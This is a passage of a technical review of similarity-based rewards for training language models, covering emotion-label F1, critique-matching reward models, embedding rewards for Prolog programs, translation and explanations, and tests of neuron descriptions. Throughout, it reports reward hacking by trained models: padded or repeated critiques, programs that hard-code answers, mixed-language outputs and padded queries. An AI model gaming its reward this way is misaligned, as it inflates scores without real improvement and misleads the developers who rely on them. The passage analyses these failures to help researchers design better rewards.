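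Liu and colleagues state that they normalise every reward to between 0 and 1, so their program may contain a cap that the formula lacks. But the outputs look more like the result of an uncapped penalty. The references typically have five to eight words, while the model's lists cluster at two. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the penalty prevents "label dumping", and the lists are clearly not padded. But a capped penalty wouldn't push a model to stop at two words when it could list five without being penalised. Other causes are possible, since F1 also discourages unlikely guesses and the model has only half a billion parameters. Liu and colleagues' tests remove the whole accuracy reward, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

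Such short lists can also leave out a good deal. If a reference covers four basic emotions, two correct words can't score above 0.67.

### A cosine reward in steps

HyDRA has another similarity reward for the evidence the model cites, such as a facial expression or a tone of voice. An embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is used to compare each cited cue with the dataset's human-verified cue descriptions, and the program keeps the highest cosine similarity. It converts each cue's cosine into one of three values, then averages these values over the cited cues.

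| Highest cosine with a reference cue | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 1 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Below 0.5 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues introduced the steps to stabilise training. The steps also limit what a model can gain from wording, because raising a cosine from 0.75 to 0.95 does not increase the reward. But a change from 0.69 to 0.70 crosses a cut-off and doubles it. The steps do little about false statements. Adding "not" often lowers a cosine only slightly, so a cue that denies what the clip shows could still receive the full reward.

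This reward averages over the model's own cues, so it is a form of precision. Unrelated filler lowers the reward, but several cues can match the same reference cue, and a single safe cue is enough for a perfect score. Removing the reward lowered HyDRA's F1 from 55.5 to 52.4 on coarse emotion categories and from 30.5 to 26.1 on fine ones, so the reward seems to help.

*Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as MER-R1, compares cues in the other direction. It matches each reference cue to the closest clause anywhere in the model's written reasoning. The reward rescales the cosine above a threshold, as in the Tibetan experiment. Because the reward is a form of recall, additional clauses can't lower it, and the formula has no length penalty.

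A separate training term discourages invented evidence by encouraging the model to change its statements about a video or its sound when part of that input is hidden. On questions about hidden video, the full system answered 76.4% correctly, compared with 59.2% for the baseline. However, this term would not stop a model from listing every real detail in the clip to try to match a few more.

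## Critiques rewarded for matching human critiques

Given a question and two responses, a generative reward model writes a critique that explains the strengths and weaknesses of each response and ends with a verdict on which is better. Developers then use the verdicts as rewards for training other models. Unlike a list of emotion words, a critique contains reasoning, which can be bad even when the verdict is right.

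Wang, Wang and colleagues trained two such models at Alibaba for *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026). They rewarded correct verdicts, and also critiques that made the same arguments as a human critique of the same two responses. Some of their scoring methods worked well on existing critiques but failed when used to train a model.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

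Training usually rewards a model only for picking the better response, whatever its critique says. Rewarding only the final answer works well in mathematics, where a model seldom reaches the right answer by chance. But when a model chooses between two responses, a guess is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever critique came before it. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It calls both factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The human critic also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors.

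To measure how often this happens, the researchers used HelpSteer3, a collection of human comparisons with written reasons. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each critique with the human one, and counted it as flawed if the two were too dissimilar. Among right verdicts, the share with flawed critiques was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.24% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On mathematics problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare.

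These rates are roughly what guessing would produce. On the same collection, the three models' verdicts were right 82%, 80% and 65% of the time. Nearly every wrong verdict came with a flawed critique. If all of them did, the verdicts that came with flawed critiques were right about 54%, 58% and 45% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from a coin toss. The rates probably overstate the problem, though, because a valid reason that the human critic didn't mention also counts as a flaw.

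In a clearer case from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that people preferred. o3 gave three of the four human reasons, including that the rejected response never named the product and broke the length limit. o3-mini gave none of them. It praised the emoji and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length. Across 1,000 comparisons, the two models had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's agreement with the human reasons was almost 50% lower.

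### How the reward works

Wang and colleagues kept the reward for a right verdict and added a bonus for similarity. With S for the similarity score between the model's critique and the human one, the reward R is:

R = −1 if the output has the wrong format

R = 0 if the verdict is wrong

R = 1 if the verdict is right and S is at most 0.5

R = 1 + λ if the verdict is right and S is above 0.5

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus.

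No embeddings are involved. A language model, GPT-5 mini, reads both critiques and follows a written procedure:

1. It checks whether the model's critique makes the same point several times. If so, S is 0.
2. It counts the core arguments in the human critique, meaning those strong enough to justify the verdict by themselves. If the human critic found a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, only that error counts.
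3. It counts the core arguments in the model's critique.
4. It matches the two sets. A match must have the same meaning and take the same side on the same response, and each of the model's arguments can match only once.
5. It computes precision, recall and F1, and uses F1 as S.

The fourth step prevents "Response A is more detailed" from matching "Response B is more detailed". The two differ by one letter, and embeddings tend to miss the difference. Allowing only one match per argument also stops a single vague complaint from matching several specific ones.

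The 0.5 threshold still leaves some room for padding. If the human critique has n core arguments, the model's has g, and m of the model's match, F1 is 2m/(n + g), which is above 0.5 when g is less than 4m − n.

| Core arguments in the human critique | Matched by the model | Most core arguments the model can make and still earn the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
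| 3 | 3 | 8 |

A critique that finds all three human arguments can add five irrelevant ones without losing reward. When the human critic names one fatal error, a critique that finds it can add only one other core argument without losing reward, even if all its points are true. But matching more arguments doesn't increase the reward of a critique already above the threshold, so the threshold also limits the incentive to add guesses.

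### Forty-nine critiques

Before training, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 of a reward model's critiques correct or incorrect by hand and used them to test several scoring methods. In one method, a language model judged each critique without a reference. The others compared it with the human critique, using either all its arguments or only the core ones. The table shows how often each method matched the labels.

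| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging without a reference | 73.5% | 49.0% | 26.5% |
| Precision, all arguments | 79.6% | 73.5% | 77.6% |
| F1, all arguments | 85.7% | 77.6% | 75.5% |
| Recall, all arguments | 93.9% | 81.6% | 75.5% |
| Precision, core arguments | 89.8% | 81.6% | 75.5% |
| F1, core arguments | 91.8% | 85.7% | 73.5% |
| Recall, core arguments | 91.8% | 85.7% | 73.5% |

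Recall over all arguments, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, did best. It got 46 critiques right (93.9%), only one more than F1 on core arguments, and with so few critiques its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 83% to 98%. Having a reference made a much larger difference, of ten critiques for the best method.

Without a reference, GPT-4o mini judged only 13 of the 49 critiques correctly, far fewer than coin tosses would get. The most likely explanation is that it approved nearly all of them and that most were flawed. If so, a scorer that rejected every critique would have been correct on about 36 of them, or 73.5%. That would match Gemini 2.5 Pro's result without a reference, and GPT-4o mini's results with a reference would be hardly any better than that scorer's.

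The researchers chose GPT-5 mini with F1 on core arguments as the training reward. GPT-5 mini cost $2 per million tokens, compared with $15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was right in 42 of the 49 cases. If the sample is representative, the reward is wrong for about one critique in seven.

### What happened under training

The researchers had first tried recall as the training reward. The model learned to produce more and more criticisms, which raised its reward while its benchmark results fell. The toy model predicts this, because extra arguments don't lower recall.

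Recall probably did well on the 49 critiques because it ignores additional arguments. A sound critique often makes a valid point that the human critic left out, and precision and F1 lower its score for that. Ignoring such points makes a scorer more accurate as long as nobody writes for the score, but a model trained on the score can exploit this by padding its critiques. The test could not have revealed this problem unless some of the 49 critiques had been heavily padded.

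F1 failed later, in longer runs. The model learned to repeat identical criticisms. Its outputs became excessively long, and the similarity reward rose implausibly while the verdicts got worse. Repetition would not have raised the reward if distinct arguments had been counted correctly, so there must have been a counting error somewhere in the scoring.

GPT-5 mini did not score every critique, because only 36,255 of the 164,062 comparisons in the main training set had a human critique. For the rest, a second network called MetaRM, trained on GPT-5 mini's scores, predicted the reward. Either model could have scored repetition as agreement, and Wang and colleagues do not distinguish between the two. They added the repetition check to GPT-5 mini's instructions, and MetaRM would then have learned it from the new scores.

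The evidence for both kinds of gaming is a short description in an appendix. It doesn't report the number of arguments or how far benchmark results fell, and it doesn't compare recall and F1 in otherwise identical runs. The account of recall is still believable because the formula predicts that behaviour. The repetition is harder to explain, and it is unknown how much the check reduced it.

MetaRM provides a better-documented case of a scorer losing accuracy during training. The researchers froze one version at the start and kept updating another on new critiques. The two began with similar accuracy, but the frozen one gradually got worse as the critiques changed. With the updated version, average benchmark scores were 0.6 points higher for one reward model and 0.8 for another.

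*CE-RM* (2026) mentions a similar gap one stage later, when reward models are used to train other models with reinforcement learning and their impressive benchmark scores have not led to comparable benefits.

### How well the repairs work

The finished method compares only core arguments, uses F1 instead of recall, checks for repetition, and gives no similarity reward after a wrong verdict. Only the last safeguard has a controlled test. Removing it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average on seven benchmarks from 63.4 to 62.8, though scores on two of the seven improved. Without it, the similarity of the model's critiques to the human ones also stagnated or fell later in training.

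This safeguard exists because a critique that leads to the wrong verdict is almost always flawed, so any similarity reward it gets is probably a scoring error. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that when the model was rewarded only for its reasons, its verdicts no longer followed from its critiques.

The repetition check is severe because one repeated point cancels the whole bonus. A critique could lose the bonus by restating its main objection in the last sentence, though the check might miss the repetition if the objection were reworded. A milder option would be to remove duplicates before counting, much as BLEU clips repeated words, so that repetition neither raises nor lowers the score. But that might not make the critiques shorter. The emotion scorer already ignored duplicates and synonyms, and the lists still filled with redundant words.

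Counting only core arguments discourages minor complaints, but it may also encourage a model to present them as serious. Wang and colleagues found that their model's critiques used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a model trained on verdicts alone. The shares of "unusable" and "critical" grew most, while those of "provides", "comprehensive" and "clear" fell most.

They take this as a sign of more specific feedback, and they may be right. Length alone probably isn't the cause, because with an exponent of 0.5 in Heaps' law, 2.7 times as many different words would take about seven times as much text. But the scorer looks for arguments strong enough to decide the verdict, and calling a response "unusable" could make a small flaw seem decisive. People would have to check whether the critiques overstated the flaws.

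Two other studies use rewards with different weaknesses. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the model lists its reasons in order of importance, and its reward is the list's average precision if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Average precision is the sum of the list's precision up to each matching reason, divided by the number of human reasons. If there are four human reasons and the model's first and third reasons match, the result is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. Irrelevant reasons near the top of the list can lower this score, but adding them at the end does not, and another match in eighth place would raise it to 0.51.

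In the study's evaluation, every model must give the same number of reasons, for example five, so longer lists cannot explain the main result. Agreement with human reasons was 25% before training, 21% after training on verdicts alone, and 37% after training with the combined reward. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% after training on verdicts alone, but was close to zero with the combined reward.

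Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, check each critique against a list of one to five key points. With m points covered correctly, u missing and e stated wrongly, their score is 2m/(2m + u + 2e). They call it an F1, but it ignores claims outside the list, so irrelevant padding doesn't lower the score. Guessing at a missing point is risky, because a wrong statement lowers the score more than leaving the point out whenever the critique already has another point right. They report that their critiques were about as long as those of the models they compared against, so the lack of a penalty for padding seems to have done little harm in a single pass through the data.

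### Gains, and a rerun without them

Wang and colleagues report an overall score of 64.8 for their 7-billion-parameter model, but its seven benchmark scores average 63.4. The same model without the similarity reward averaged 61.6, so the gain is 1.9 points, not the 3.2 implied by the reported scores. All seven scores rose, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The model also beat two rival reward models built on the same base, which averaged 57.6 and 59.0, but those were trained on different data.

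Li and colleagues later reran the method as a baseline for their own. The table compares average benchmark accuracy with and without a reward for matching human reasons. The benchmarks differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study | Model trained | Verdict only | With reward for reasons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.6 | 63.4 | +1.9 |
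| Li and colleagues, rerun | Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 66.3 | +0.3 |
| Li and colleagues, rerun | Gemma3-12B | 67.4 | 67.2 | −0.2 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | Qwen3-14B | 76.8 | 82.9 | +6.1 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.3 | 84.6 | +4.3 |

The rerun found essentially no benefit. But it used 60,000 comparisons instead of 164,000 and trained only small add-on layers instead of the whole model. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. Li and colleagues also reran the average-precision method, which did slightly worse than training on verdicts alone (65.9 for both with Qwen3-4B after rounding, and 66.6 against 67.4 with Gemma3-12B). However, they could train it only on the 12,000 comparisons that had human critiques, which put it at a disadvantage.

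Their own key-point score contributed more, since removing it from the reward lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.2 for Gemma3-12B. Matching human reasons can apparently help, but how much depends heavily on how the reward is built and who runs the experiment.

The reward models' effect on other models is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues used their reward model and its verdict-only counterpart to train two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps each. The copy trained with the similarity version won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, averaged over four language-model judges. Its responses were shorter, so a preference for longer responses cannot explain the result. In the rerun, the equivalent difference was about half a point on a creative-writing benchmark (19.7 against 19.2) and smaller on two others.

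## Embedding similarity as a training reward

The critique rewards relied on a language model to compare arguments. Comparing embeddings takes less compute because a small network can process each text in one pass. Several groups have made cosine similarity to a reference text a large part of the reward. The cosine may then rise without the outputs improving, and detecting this requires a second measure.

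### Programs that can be run

In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve school arithmetic problems by writing programs in Prolog, a language in which an interpreter derives answers from stated facts and rules. They could check whether an answer was right by running the program. A good program also explains the answer by naming the quantities in the problem and showing how they combine.

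The first set of rewards were for correct answers, valid syntax and the required layout. The second set added a similarity score that averages two numbers. One is the cosine between the embeddings of the model's program and a reference program. The other is the share of the reference's predicate names (the labels of its facts and rules) that the model's program also uses. This share is a form of recall, so extra names can't lower it.

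The table compares the two sets on 375 problems, with one attempt at each. A program has "valid structure" if it contains at least one predicate besides the one that returns the answer, and at least one arithmetic constraint.

| Prompt | Right answers, without → with similarity reward | Similarity to reference | Valid structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal template | 77.9% → 80.3% | 3.2 → 17.6 | 0.0% → 0.3% |
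| Structured layout | 85.3% → 73.6% | 5.6 → 29.1 | 1.1% → 3.2% |
| Every number a named fact | 34.4% → 33.1% | 31.2 → 33.3 | 49.6% → 46.4% |
| Review of own reasoning | 74.4% → 79.7% | 1.6 → 4.5 | 0.8% → 0.0% |

Similarity rose with all four prompts, but accuracy rose with two and fell with two. Only one of these accuracy changes, a 12-point fall, is clearly too large to be chance. The prompts rank in nearly opposite orders on the two measures. The prompt that required named facts had the highest similarity reward throughout training but produced the fewest right answers. When the model could try up to 20 times to get a numeric result, adding the similarity reward raised accuracy by 6.7 points with the named-facts prompt, lowered it by 5.3 points with the structured prompt, and hardly changed it with the other two.

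The paper describes the similarity figures as averages, but nearly all of them are exact multiples of 1/375, so they are more likely the percentage of programs that scored above some cutoff.

The last column is more worrying than the accuracy figures. With the structured prompt, similarity rose fivefold while valid structure stayed rare. Under the first set of rewards, the model given this prompt reasoned mostly in ordinary language and used Prolog only for the final calculation. In one printed example, the program just states the result, "C = 10", without calculating anything. Such a program can still resemble the reference, because every reference begins with the same line and ends with the same predicate. If the scorer counts every name followed by a bracket, an answer-only program would share three of the four names in the paper's example of a typical reference.

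Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking and attribute it to the correctness reward, because running a program tests its answer but not whether it contains the reasoning. Their third set of rewards gives credit for extra predicates and constraints up to a cap, and cuts that credit by 80% if the program hard-codes its answer. With the structured prompt, valid structure rose to 66.9%, but accuracy fell to 64.3%. With repeated attempts, valid structure was 89.6% and accuracy was 83.7%, so most of the lost accuracy was recoverable.

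### Paying nothing below a threshold

The Tibetan study by Zhang and colleagues ignores low similarities. With s for the cosine between output and reference, and τ for the threshold, the reward is

R = 0 if s ≤ τ

R = (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if s > τ

The paper sets τ near the similarity the model had reached before reinforcement learning, but doesn't report its value. If τ was 0.56, the average similarity on translation at that stage, an output with a cosine similarity of 0.72 would get a reward of (0.72 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.36.

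The threshold blocks credit for text that is merely on topic, as long as τ is high enough for the embedding model. The rescaling has less effect than it seems to, because the training method, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of the outputs sampled for a prompt and divides by their standard deviation. If all eight outputs are above the threshold, this cancels the rescaling, apart from its effect on the weight of similarity relative to other rewards. Above τ, any rise in the cosine still increases the reward, whether it comes from better content or a lucky guess. The stepped cosine reward for emotion cues, by contrast, stopped increasing at a cosine of 0.7.

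The results are mixed but include real gains.

| Model | Translation: BLEU | Translation: similarity | Headlines: ROUGE-L | Headlines: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.395 | 0.559 | 0.220 | 0.577 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.452 | 0.716 | 0.253 | 0.640 |
| Supervised training on all the data | 0.601 | 0.828 | 0.310 | 0.650 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L rose although neither was part of the reward, so the model did more than exploit the embeddings. However, a model trained to imitate the references scored higher on every metric, including the similarity that reinforcement learning was meant to increase. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, preferred the imitating model's translations by 59.2% to 33.5%, but preferred the reinforcement learning model's headlines by 51.2% to 35.1%. Imitation may have helped less with headlines because there are more good ways to write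 them. Reinforcement learning also did less damage to the model's Chinese. After translation training, the reinforcement learning model scored 47.0 on a reading test and the imitating model scored 41.8.

The study reports gaming that involves language rather than length. Without a check on the script, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. The check adds 1 to the reward for a consistent output, while similarity can add up to 1.5. With τ at 0.56, a mixed output would need a cosine about 0.29 higher to earn the same reward, so a consistent output should nearly always score higher.

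The ablation is weaker evidence of gaming than it first appears. Similarity was 0.716 with the embedding reward and the script check, 0.638 with BLEU and the script check, and 0.618 with all three. With BLEU and the embedding reward but no script check, it fell to 0.231, far below where training began. If mixing languages inflated cosine similarity, the score should have stayed high, so that run looks more like a breakdown in training. No run used the embedding reward alone, and comparing runs by similarity favours the embedding reward because it directly rewards similarity.

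Zhang and colleagues also tried a reward for keeping to a suitable length. It did not improve the translations, and it lowered the score on the Chinese test by about two points. Translations and headlines leave little room for padding anyway.

### Longer answers

Explanations leave more room. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. Each question had an explanation by a tutor. Because explanations tend to have high cosines with one another, the reward subtracts a second cosine:

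R = 4 · [cos(output, tutor's explanation) − cos(output, average embedding)]

The average comes from a random sample of texts in the dataset. The subtraction addresses the worst case in the toy model, in which irrelevant points raise the cosine because all points share some direction. Suppose again that the reference answer has four points and that any two different points have a cosine of 0.5. If the average embedding is exactly the shared direction, the scores before multiplying by 4 are:

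| Explanation | Cosine with reference | Cosine with average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct point | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Four correct points | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Four correct, four irrelevant | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Four irrelevant | 0.80 | 0.89 | −0.09 |

Padding an explanation now removes almost all of its reward. But an explanation with one correct point gets most of the reward that one with four gets, so in this model the reward does little to encourage completeness. It also adds nothing to address negation.

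The model trained with the embedding reward ranked highest when three language models compared explanations in pairs. On the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, it scored 1554, against 1507 for ROUGE-L, 1481 for a language-model judge as the reward, and 1467 for the baseline. Its 47-point lead over ROUGE-L means winning about 57% of comparisons. Accuracy was 0.580 or 0.581 for all three rewards, so the advantage lies in the explanations. No people rated the explanations. Pappone and colleagues don't report how long the explanations were, and they warn that the reward could still be gamed.

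BERTScore did worse in a study that included human ratings. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, used several rewards to train small models on open questions and instructions, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. With BERTScore as the reward, the average grade fell from 3.59 to 3.49 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 3.21 to 2.47 for a model half that size. Four of the researchers also graded the larger model's answers without knowing which model wrote them. They saw essentially no change (3.21 before, 3.23 after) and found the answers generic. For example, when asked to categorise a list of AI technologies, the model defined each one instead.

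The answers did not get longer, however, averaging 180 words after training, compared with 194 before and about 185 in the datasets. Training with a reward model that used no reference text produced answers of 710 words. Li and colleagues suggest that BERTScore varied too little to give a strong signal. Rewarding similarity to a reference answer may therefore limit length even when it does little to improve quality.

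Guessing can still raise a model's reward without a visible increase in length. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrote video-search queries and received its reward from a relevance scorer that used no reference text. The model learned to add clauses naming several things the user might want. The scorer processed only the text within a length limit, so text beyond the limit did not affect the reward.

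### Shared words in medical reasoning

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, tried a reward based on word overlap. It compares the reasoning a model writes before answering a multiple-choice medical question with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reward is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either text, multiplied by a factor that discounts repetitive text.

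Repeating a word can't raise k/U, and the discount lowers the score. Adding a new word raises the expected score if its chance of matching exceeds k/(U + k + 1). When two texts of 100 distinct words each share 30, U is 170 and the threshold is 30/201, or about 15%. The reward therefore discourages repetition and encourages a varied vocabulary, even if each new word probably won't match. It also ignores how the words are connected.

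The alternative to embedding similarity uses a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which drug may treat which disease. Each question comes from a chain of these facts, and the reward depends on the share of the chain's entity words that appear in the reasoning. General medical prose doesn't raise the reward, which prevents some inflation through style. But the score measures recall, so naming more diseases and drugs can't lower it. It also doesn't check whether the reasoning links them correctly.

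Kansal and Jha conclude that the path reward works better and that the shared-word reward encourages imitation of style, but their results support this only weakly. Before reinforcement learning, their 8-billion-parameter model answered 65.0% of the test questions correctly. The next table gives its accuracy after reinforcement learning, which also rewarded correct answers in every run.

| Training questions | Shared words | Path | Right answers only |
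|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 68.0% | 67.5% | 69.4% |
| 10,000 | 65.7% | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| 24,660 | 65.8% | 68.4% | 70.2% |

The shared-word reward beat the path reward in two of three runs, but both did worse than rewarding right answers alone. When the model had first trained on worked examples and wrong answers were heavily penalized, adding the path reward raised accuracy from 79.5% to 82.2%. With an ordinary correctness reward, adding it lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 68.0%, so the results depend heavily on the set-up. After the worked examples, the shared-word reward was used only in a run that combined every reward, so that run's score of 55.2% can't be attributed to any one of them.

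### Credit once per reference step

*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits how often a match can be rewarded. The models carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation or shop on a simulated website. The model attempts each task eight times, and the longest successful attempt becomes the reference. A cross-encoder, a network that reads two texts together instead of embedding them separately, compares each step of a failed attempt with the reference steps.

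To earn credit, a match must score at least 0.6 and reach a reference step beyond the furthest one already credited. The credit is (score − 0.4)/0.6, so a score of 0.7 earns 0.5. A failed attempt can therefore earn credit at most once per reference step, however long it runs or however often it repeats itself. The simulator determines success separately, so the credit never turns a failure into a success.

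A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with these credits succeeded on 93.7% of the household tasks and 74.8% of the shopping tasks, compared with published results of 86.7% and 65.0% for the same method without them. When Xu and colleagues allowed repeated credit, household success fell to 90.1%. The drop is consistent with repetition inflating the reward, but results varied so much between the three training runs that it could be chance.

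The ordering rule applies only to the reference steps. The program takes the failed steps in an order that depends on their text length, a by-product of how the software balances its workload, so an attempt could earn credit for the right steps in the wrong order. Taking the steps in their actual order gave 90.4%, again within the range of chance. The actual order would matter more for explanations, since a chain of causes has a direction, though two good explanations may also present the same points in different orders.

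Under this rule, a wrong step can still earn credit if it reads like a right one. This had little chance of happening in the household tasks, where 74% of the credited steps in a sample from early training were exact copies of steps from successful attempts. Xu and colleagues also tried the method on mathematics and code and saw no clear improvement. They think the cross-encoder could not tell a correct step from a subtly wrong one.

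## Descriptions of neurons, matched to a label or tested on the network

A neuron in a neural network turns each input into a number, called its activation. Researchers who want to know what a network has learned often describe a neuron in a few words, such as "dogs" or "city names", meaning that inputs of this kind give it a high activation. They can check the description against a reference answer, as in the earlier cases. They can also use it to predict the neuron's activations, then run the network and compare the predictions with the actual activations. This second check, called a functional test, needs no reference text.

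Most neurons have no reference answer, because nobody knows in advance what they respond to. The exceptions are the neurons in the last layer of an image classifier, which has one for each class. The "sea lion" neuron is trained to activate strongly when the picture shows a sea lion, so the class name can serve as its reference answer.

### Class names as references

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) used class names to compare automatic ways of describing neurons. Its own method needs a collection of pictures and a list of candidate words. CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and text in one space, measures how well each word fits each picture. The method records the neuron's activation on every picture and chooses the word that best fits the pictures with the highest activations.

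The score is the cosine between the embeddings of the chosen word and the class name, computed with two embedding models. The table gives averages for the output neurons of a classifier with 1,000 classes. The two older methods are Network Dissection, which chooses from a fixed list of concepts, and MILAN, which writes free text.

| Method | Words available | Cosine (CLIP) | Cosine (all-mpnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
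| Network Dissection | Fixed list of concepts | 0.693 | 0.295 |
| MILAN | Any | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| CLIP-Dissect | The same fixed list | 0.739 | 0.420 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 10,000 common words | 0.766 | 0.470 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common words | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect | The 1,000 class names | 0.990 | 0.975 |

The four CLIP-Dissect rows use the same algorithm and pictures, so the jump from 0.526 to 0.975 comes entirely from the word list. When the list includes the class names, the program only has to pick the right one, which it did for 95% of the neurons, and an exact match has a cosine of 1. A list of single words doesn't contain "sea lion", so the closest available label may be "seals". MILAN can write anything but is unlikely to produce the exact class name. Oikarinen and Weng account for this in their exact-match counts, which they report only for methods that have the right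 answer on their list, but not in their cosine comparison.

Part of the advantage is legitimate, because "sea lion" is a better description of that neuron than "seals". But the result doesn't carry over to hidden neurons, where nobody knows which words the list should contain.

The cosine also gives generous partial credit for wrong class names. Exact matches account for 0.95 of the 0.975 average, so the 5% of neurons that got the wrong class name must average about 0.49, almost as high as the average for the best common word. The ranking of methods also depends on the embedding model, since MILAN scores higher than Network Dissection with one and lower with the other.

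### Pictures made from the description

Class names exist only for output neurons. For hidden ones, researchers have asked people to describe the pictures with the highest activations, then scored automatic descriptions against the human ones with BERTScore. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, object that such a reference describes a few extreme pictures, which may not represent how the neuron usually behaves. They propose a functional test with three steps:

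1. A text-to-image model draws a set of pictures, for example 50, from the description.
2. The program runs the network on these pictures and on ordinary control pictures, and records the neuron's activation for each.
3. It compares the two sets of activations.

The main measure is the AUC. Every generated picture is paired with every control picture, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the generated picture has the higher activation. It is 1 if every generated picture has a higher activation than every control, and about 0.5 if the description is irrelevant. Suppose the control pictures have activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the generated ones have 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The generated pictures have higher activations than 3, 3 and 4 of the controls, respectively, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. A second measure is the difference between the mean activations divided by the standard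 deviation of the control activations, which is 1.03 here.

Kopf and colleagues checked the test on 50 output neurons in each of four classifiers. For ResNet18, the true class names had an average AUC of 0.98, and randomly chosen names averaged 0.47. In the other three classifiers, true names averaged 0.99 and random names averaged 0.44 to 0.49. But the scores of random names had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a wrong description of a single neuron can easily reach 0.7.

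Under this test, two descriptions that lead to the same pictures get the same score, even if they differ in wording or length. Padding might still raise the score if a description lists several objects, because the pictures may show all of them, and the neuron may respond to one.

Descriptions that are too narrow also lose very little of their score, because the test measures something closer to precision than to recall. Suppose a neuron responds to ten breeds of dog and the description names only one. If the control pictures cover 1,000 classes equally, the other nine breeds make up 0.9% of them, so the omission can lower the AUC by at most about 0.01.

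Kopf and colleagues then compared three methods on hidden neurons in six networks.

| Method | Range of average AUC |
|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.44 to 0.65 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.78 to 0.95 |
| INVERT | 0.73 to 0.96 |

MILAN scores low partly because it often produces descriptions, such as "white areas" or "nothing", that are hard for the image generator to draw. Kopf and colleagues reply that a description should be understandable to people in any case. This is fair for "nothing" but less so for "white areas", since a neuron in an early layer may well respond to white areas.

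INVERT has the opposite advantage, because it chooses its descriptions by maximising an AUC of its own. On the second measure, CLIP-Dissect did better than INVERT in all four convolutional networks. A functional test can therefore favour methods that optimise something similar, just as a cosine with the class name favours methods that have access to the class names.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) builds a test similar to CoSy into its method for describing neurons. A language model proposes five descriptions of a neuron, an image generator makes ten pictures for each, and the program chooses a description largely by how strongly the neuron responds to the pictures. This is a sensible way to write descriptions, but a high CoSy score would be weaker evidence for them, because the method has already selected for something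 very close to that score.

### Predicting activations from text

In language models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually describe features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations in one layer as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Each direction is a feature, and the feature's activation is the amount of that direction in the sum.

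In the usual functional test for a feature, a language model called a simulator reads the description and predicts the feature's activation on each word piece of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The following example uses invented numbers for a feature that responds to cities.

| | Flights | from | Tokyo | to | Paris | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
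| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | – |
| "City names" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.98 |
| "Cities in Asia" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| "City names and travel words" | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.66 |
| "City names and food" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.98 |

Saying "city names" at greater length would not change the predictions, so it would not raise the score. Adding "travel words" lowers the score because it leads to a false prediction for "Flights". Adding "food" is just as wrong but does not lower the score, because the text doesn't mention food. Padding therefore lowers a simulator-based score only if the test texts contain what it names.

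### Gold labels put to the test

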